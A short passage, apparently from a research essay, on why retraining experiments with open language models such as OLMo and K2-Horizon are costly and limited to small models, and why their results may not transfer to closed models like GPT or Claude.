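Most of these models are also much smaller than leading commercial ones. K2-Horizon's 375-billion-parameter model is an exception, but few researchers could afford to retrain it on edited data. Even for OLMo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the full process costs about $2.75 million, so comparing two such models could cost over $5 million. Retraining experiments will mostly use small models, which may never develop some of the mechanisms that matter in large ones.

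Results from open models may not carry over to GPT or Claude, whose developers use proprietary crawls, licensed data and their own later training. A slope measured on small OLMo-style models would be a reasonable first guess for a large closed model trained mainly on web text, but a much weaker guess for one trained largely on synthetic text. Comparing K2-Horizon 7B with Qwen3-8B could show whether a mechanism found in a fully open model also appears in an open-weight model of similar shape, but it could not show whether shared text was the reason.
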